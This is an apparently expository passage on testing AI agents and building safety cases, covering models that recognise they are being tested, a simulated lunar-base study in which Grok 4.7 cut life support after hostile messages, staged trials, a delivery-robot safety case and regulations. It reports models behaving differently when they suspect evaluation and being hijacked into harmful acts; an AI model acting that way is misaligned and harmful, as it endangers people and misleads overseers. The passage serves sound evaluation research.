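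Li and colleagues recommend reporting such scores next to the results of safety tests. A high score is a sign that the results may not carry over, but it can't be used to correct them, because it measures what a model can recognise when asked. The formula above requires how often the model suspects a test without being asked, and what it does then. The model might also answer dishonestly. In at least one case, according to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

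### Removing the clues

A tester can try to make the test harder to recognise. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, had language models run the life support of a simulated lunar base while messages tried to persuade them to switch it off. In early runs, the agents worked out that the base was simulated. Their reports showed what had given it away, and Habdank corrected each clue:

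| Clue | Correction |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings of zero at the start | Run the base for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over |
| Timestamps counting up from zero | Use realistic calendar dates |
| Two readings in a row with the same time | Advance the clock slightly with every command |
| Placeholder names for the crew | Use the names of living astronauts |
| Sensor names typical of the simulator | Use realistic equipment names |

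After the corrections, the agents stopped calling the base a simulation in their reports, but where the models also returned their reasoning, many still called it one there. Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulation" in its reasoning in 54 of 72 episodes before any hostile message had arrived. The corrections seemed to have worked because Habdank had judged them by the reports. A tester should check the effect of such changes on more than one kind of output, though an agent may still recognise the test without writing anything about it.

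Calling the base a simulation did not make Grok 4.7 act more safely. When the hostile messages came through a channel it had been told to trust, it cut life support in all six episodes, including five in which it had already referred to a simulation. When the messages came from a peer, it referred to a simulation in five of six episodes and never cut life support. How much it trusted the messages explains the difference better than whether it recognised the simulation. Counting mentions of a simulation is a rough measure of recognition, however, because an agent can mention one while reasoning about how the equipment works.

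The order of events can also suggest to a model that it is being tested. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks first. Hazards may seem suspicious if every task contains one, which is another reason to mix in harmless tasks.

Clues that a scenario is a test are harder to remove when a language model simulates the environment, as in Anthropic's replication. Anthropic notes that messages supposedly from people may read as if a language model had written them. The simulated world may also contradict itself. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the state of a software environment, a command and the code that carries it out, and asked them to predict the new state. When the command changed nothing, the models were right at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 22% of cases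 when the command changed one or two entries, and in 4% when it changed seven or more.

The scoring counted any mismatch as an error, and the models answered without extended reasoning, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether agents notice the errors. But an agent that deletes a file and later finds it still there has good reason to doubt that its environment is real. Where possible, testers should run real software on an isolated machine and use a language model only to simulate the people in the scenario.

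### Starting from real use

Testers can also build the test from records of real use, so that its details are authentic. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. The tester can then compare how the model behaves in these conversations and in constructed scenarios. If it acts unsafely in 2% of constructed cases and 6% of comparable real ones, the constructed test is probably missing some unsafe behaviour.

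The comparison is fair only if the records match the model's own situation. Li and colleagues found that models of every family rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than transcripts by other models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. The researchers recommend using records from the same family as the model under test, but a developer has no records of real use for a model it has not released. Also, as with replayed driving logs, if the model gives a command that differs from the original, the record does not contain the result, so someone has to simulate what happens next.

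A staged trial avoids this by giving the agent real work whose effects people can undo. Suppose an agent clears out old data from a live database, and the system keeps everything it deletes for 30 days so that staff can restore anything deleted by mistake. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent requests without a wrong deletion would show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong deletions is below 1 in 1,000 for similar requests. The trial has to include enough unclear requests, since routine ones may give the agent no reason to exceed its permission.

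The safeguard can itself affect the result. An agent that knows it can recover the data may reasonably delete more freely, so its record is weak evidence of how it would treat data it could not restore. Hiding the safeguard makes the agent's choices more informative, but only until it finds the copies. Some actions, such as sending a message, publishing a package or pouring bleach into acid, cannot be undone. For those, the system can hold each command until a person approves it, and the tester can count how often the agent proposes something unsafe. That count may also be misleading, because an agent that knows a person checks every command may propose things it would not do alone.

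## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

By the end of testing, a developer has many separate results, such as a proof about the agent's decisions, error rates for its beliefs and a count of runs without a failure. Each result holds only under its own conditions, and someone has to judge whether together they justify letting the agent operate. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and defence industries have long set out their reasoning for such judgements in a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

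### A delivery robot at a crossing

A robot that delivers groceries might travel along the pavement at 1.25 m/s, about walking pace, and use pedestrian crossings without traffic lights. If the road is 9 m wide and the robot is 1 m long, it must travel 10 m to get clear, which takes 8 seconds. A car at 15 m/s covers 120 m in that time. Drivers are supposed to give way, but the robot's makers decide not to count on it, so the robot may set off only if every vehicle within 120 m has stopped.

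The top claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe at 40 listed crossings in one town, by day and in dry weather. "Acceptably safe" needs a definition. Hawkins and colleagues leave it to others, noting that people may not tolerate the same risk from a machine as from a system that people control. Suppose the makers and the town agree that fewer than 1 crossing in 10,000 may be dangerous, meaning that the robot hits someone, forces a driver to brake hard or leaves a person stuck in the road. Six claims support the top one:

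| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right: a robot that knows of every moving vehicle within 120 m can cross safely | The calculation above and measured vehicle speeds at each crossing | Some drivers reach 20 m/s, which requires 160 m |
| The robot's model meets the requirement | Logged beliefs compared with ground truth, including how long misses last | A parked van hides the road beyond 50 m, and the model shows that stretch as empty |
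| Its decisions are safe if its beliefs are true | A model checker's proof over all combinations of beliefs | The robot has no belief about a wheelchair user who needs the dropped kerb where it is waiting |
| The tests sampled the situations well | Coverage of all pairs of listed factors, a search for failures and replayed logs | Nobody listed electric scooters |
| The remaining risk is below the limit | 30,000 supervised crossings, none of them dangerous | Most took place at two quiet crossings, or before the latest software update |
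| The monitor and the fallback work | Planted faults, and a record of how early each alarm came | The fallback is to stop, and the robot may be in the middle of the road |

Engineers call such a doubt a *defeater*. The makers have to either show that it is unfounded, change the robot, or narrow the top claim. In the parked van example, they could make the robot treat the hidden stretch as unseen and go to another crossing.

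Writing the claims down together exposes gaps between them. If one team shows that the robot reliably detects vehicles up to 100 m away, and another proves that its decisions are safe if it knows of every vehicle within 120 m, both teams can report success, but the robot may still set off when an undetected car is 110 m away. If the driver doesn't slow down, the car will arrive 0.7 seconds before the robot is out of the way.

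Small doubts also add up. If the makers are 95% sure of each of the six claims and the doubts are independent, they should be only 74% sure that all six are true. In the worst case, where no two doubts overlap, they should be only 70% sure. These percentages are judgements, so they are mainly useful for showing which claim most needs work. Often that will be the second claim, that the agent's internal account matches its environment. Leahy and colleagues write that it is not clear how to verify this, so the evidence for it has to come from samples.

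### What the main frameworks require

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its main author was Phil Koopman, who criticised Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre. The standard requires a safety case and lists topics for the case to cover, but does not set a pass mark for accuracy. The scope statement in the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to the lists. That edition also revised the requirements for sensors and for tracking objects, the function that failed in Uber's car. The third edition added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and was still the newest in mid-2026.

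The University of York's guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues (current version 1.1, July 2026), has no legal force either. It treats situation awareness more directly than the other frameworks do. For each point where the agent makes a decision, engineers list the possible states of the surroundings, the agent's possible beliefs about them and the available actions, then work out the outcome of each combination. In the guidance's example, a robot that keeps going will hit an object in its path whether or not it knows the object is there, and a robot that knows and stops may block the way. At the crossing, the same exercise would include a robot that is halfway across, wrongly believes a car is coming, and stops in the road.

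Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief out of the final description of a hazard, because a false belief is only one possible cause. The hazard is that the robot sets off while a car is approaching, and the safety case has to rule this out whether the cause is that the robot missed the car, had a bad rule or ignored what it knew. They require a separate argument that the system remains safe outside its intended conditions, for example if rain starts while the robot is travelling. Their guidance covers only work done before release.

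The United Nations rules for automated driving are the nearest to law. They consist of a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, which lets countries recognise one another's approvals. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), both contain the same technical requirements. The UN's vehicle forum approved both in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new framework would do so in about a month. The formal notice, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

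According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), both forms require manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and to present a safety case. Manufacturers must also show that their simulation tools are credible, have their safety management audited, and monitor the vehicles in use. UN News reports that the benchmark is the performance of a competent human driver. The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. Much of the decision therefore depends on how the authority judges the safety case, and guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in spring 2026.

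The European Union has approval rules that set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging simulation results. Regulation No. 185 probably wouldn't cover a small pavement robot, since GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has adopted a code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes the code as goal-based and gives the goal as making these ships as safe as conventional ones. The ships must also comply with IMO's mandatory treaties. One of these, the collision regulations, has long required every vessel to keep a lookout good enough for a full appraisal of the situation and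 the risk of collision. This rule requires situation awareness, but it was written for human sailors and gives no error rate that a tester could check.

Under the IMO's safety code for autonomous ships, the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board, according to *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (PortCalls, 2026). The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032, according to *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

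### Allowing less than the developer asked for

Whoever judges the case can also approve a narrower claim. Suppose the robot reliably detects vehicles only up to 80 m away. On roads where drivers keep to 20 mph (about 9 m/s), it needs a detection range of 72 m, so it could start with those crossings.

Lowering an agent's speed usually makes its errors less dangerous, but this robot would be less safe if it crossed more slowly. At 1 m/s, it would take 10 seconds to cross and would need information about vehicles 150 m away. At 2 m/s, that distance would fall to 75 m, but a collision with a pedestrian would have more than two and a half times as much energy as at 1.25 m/s. The makers might let the robot speed up only when nobody else is on the crossing. For a software agent, the equivalent of lowering its speed is withdrawing permissions, such as letting it read a database but not change it.

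HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering firm, proposes that the manufacturer of a low-speed automated vehicle submit a safety case for the vehicle, and that the operator submit one for its deployment. For the delivery robot, the manufacturer could show that it detects vehicles up to 120 m away when its view is clear, and the operator could show that the view is clear for at least 120 m at each crossing. If a hedge grows and blocks the view at a crossing, the operator's argument fails even though the robot has not changed.

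Another option is to have a remote assistant approve each crossing. If 100 robots each cross 30 times a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, the approvals take about 17 hours of work a day. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, the assistants will see only about three unsafe requests a day and may get used to approving everything. The operator can test for this by mixing in recorded unsafe requests that no robot will act on. The assistant's beliefs need testing too, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

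Restrictions can then come off in stages:

| Stage | Supervision | Condition for moving on | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person walks beside each robot | 3,000 crossings without a dangerous decision | One dangerous decision, even if the person prevents harm |
| 2 | A remote assistant approves each crossing | 30,000 crossings without an unsafe request | One unsafe request, or an assistant who approves a planted one |
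| 3 | The robot decides alone | None | One injury, or four dangerous crossings in a month |

By the 3/n rule, the first stage supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and the second a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Both stages are judged by what the robot decided, because a careful supervisor could otherwise make a poor robot look safe. Each stage also needs a minimum length, because the full fleet would complete the second in ten days, which might all be dry and in the school holidays. The makers should fix the stopping conditions before the first crossing, because afterwards they will be tempted to explain away a failure.

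### Measurements that reopen the decision

The limit of four dangerous crossings a month is set so that the operator will rarely stop a good fleet but will almost always notice one whose rate has reached the maximum allowed, 1 in 10,000. The fleet makes about 90,000 crossings a month. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it will average 0.9 dangerous crossings a month and have four or more in only about 1% of months. If the rate rises to 1 in 10,000, the average becomes nine, and four or more will occur in about 98% of months.

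Other measurements can show that a claim has failed before anyone is in danger:

- *Vehicle speeds.* If drivers at one crossing often exceed 15 m/s, 120 m is too short there.
- *Errors in the robot's beliefs.* Staff can check a random sample of logs against the recordings each week, sorted by distance and weather.
- *Unfamiliar encounters.* If the tests suggested that 0.3% of encounters would be of a new kind and the figure in use is 2%, the tests did not sample this town well.
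- *Monitor alarms.* A sudden fall matters as much as a rise, because the monitor may have stopped working.
- *Outside reports.* Drivers, pedestrians and street cameras can reveal events that the robot never registered.

Changes to the software, the sensors or the route should also reopen the decision. ISO's technical specification for self-driving vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, has sections on monitoring in the field and managing changes during operation. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the product of three workshops in 2019 and 2020, likewise concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, "not once and for all".

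A measurement doesn't settle what to do next. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes but doesn't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. They also discuss safety cases that change with the system after release, and the more ambitious idea of an agent that reruns its own tests. Someone would then have to verify the part of the agent that runs them.

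### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's recent safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. After 30,000 crossings without an incident, the delivery robot's makers could likewise come to treat the parked-van case as a formality.

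Critics also complain that a neat diagram hides how uncertain its assumptions are. The assumption "Vehicles travel at no more than 15 m/s" looks the same in the diagram whether it comes from a year of measurements or from a road sign.

Defenders of safety cases have changed the method in response. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), from Bloomfield's firm Adelard, includes patterns for such doubts. Hawkins and colleagues mark the points in an argument where authors must separately justify their confidence, and suggest that an independent expert review the list of hazards. Defenders can also reply that a developer who only follows a checklist makes the same assumptions without writing them down.

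That last reply is persuasive because an operator can monitor the 15 m/s assumption only if someone has stated it. Independent review is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser as well. A reviewer needs access to the raw logs, time to run their own tests, and no stake in the release. There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases, even improved ones, make systems safer than other methods do.

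### Language-model agents

No developer of language-model agents appears to have published a safety case arguing that its agents understand their surroundings well enough to act safely. The closest published arguments are reports Anthropic has issued since 2025, arguing that the risk of its models deliberately sabotaging work is very low. A model that has no intention of sabotaging work can still attack a stranger's server because it believes the server is part of an exercise. Anthropic's September 2026 investigation measured such beliefs, but it explained incidents that had already happened and set no maximum error rate for releasing an agent.

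In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed treating a model's failure on tests of situational awareness as evidence of safety, because a model that knows too little about itself and its environment can't work secretly against its developers. This argument weakens as models improve, whereas the case for the delivery robot strengthens as the robot's model of its situation gets more accurate.

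A developer could apply the robot's six claims to the agent that clears out old data. The second claim would be the hardest to support, unless the agent's password works only on the practice copy. The safety case would then depend on whether the password fails on the live database, which an engineer can check in a few minutes.
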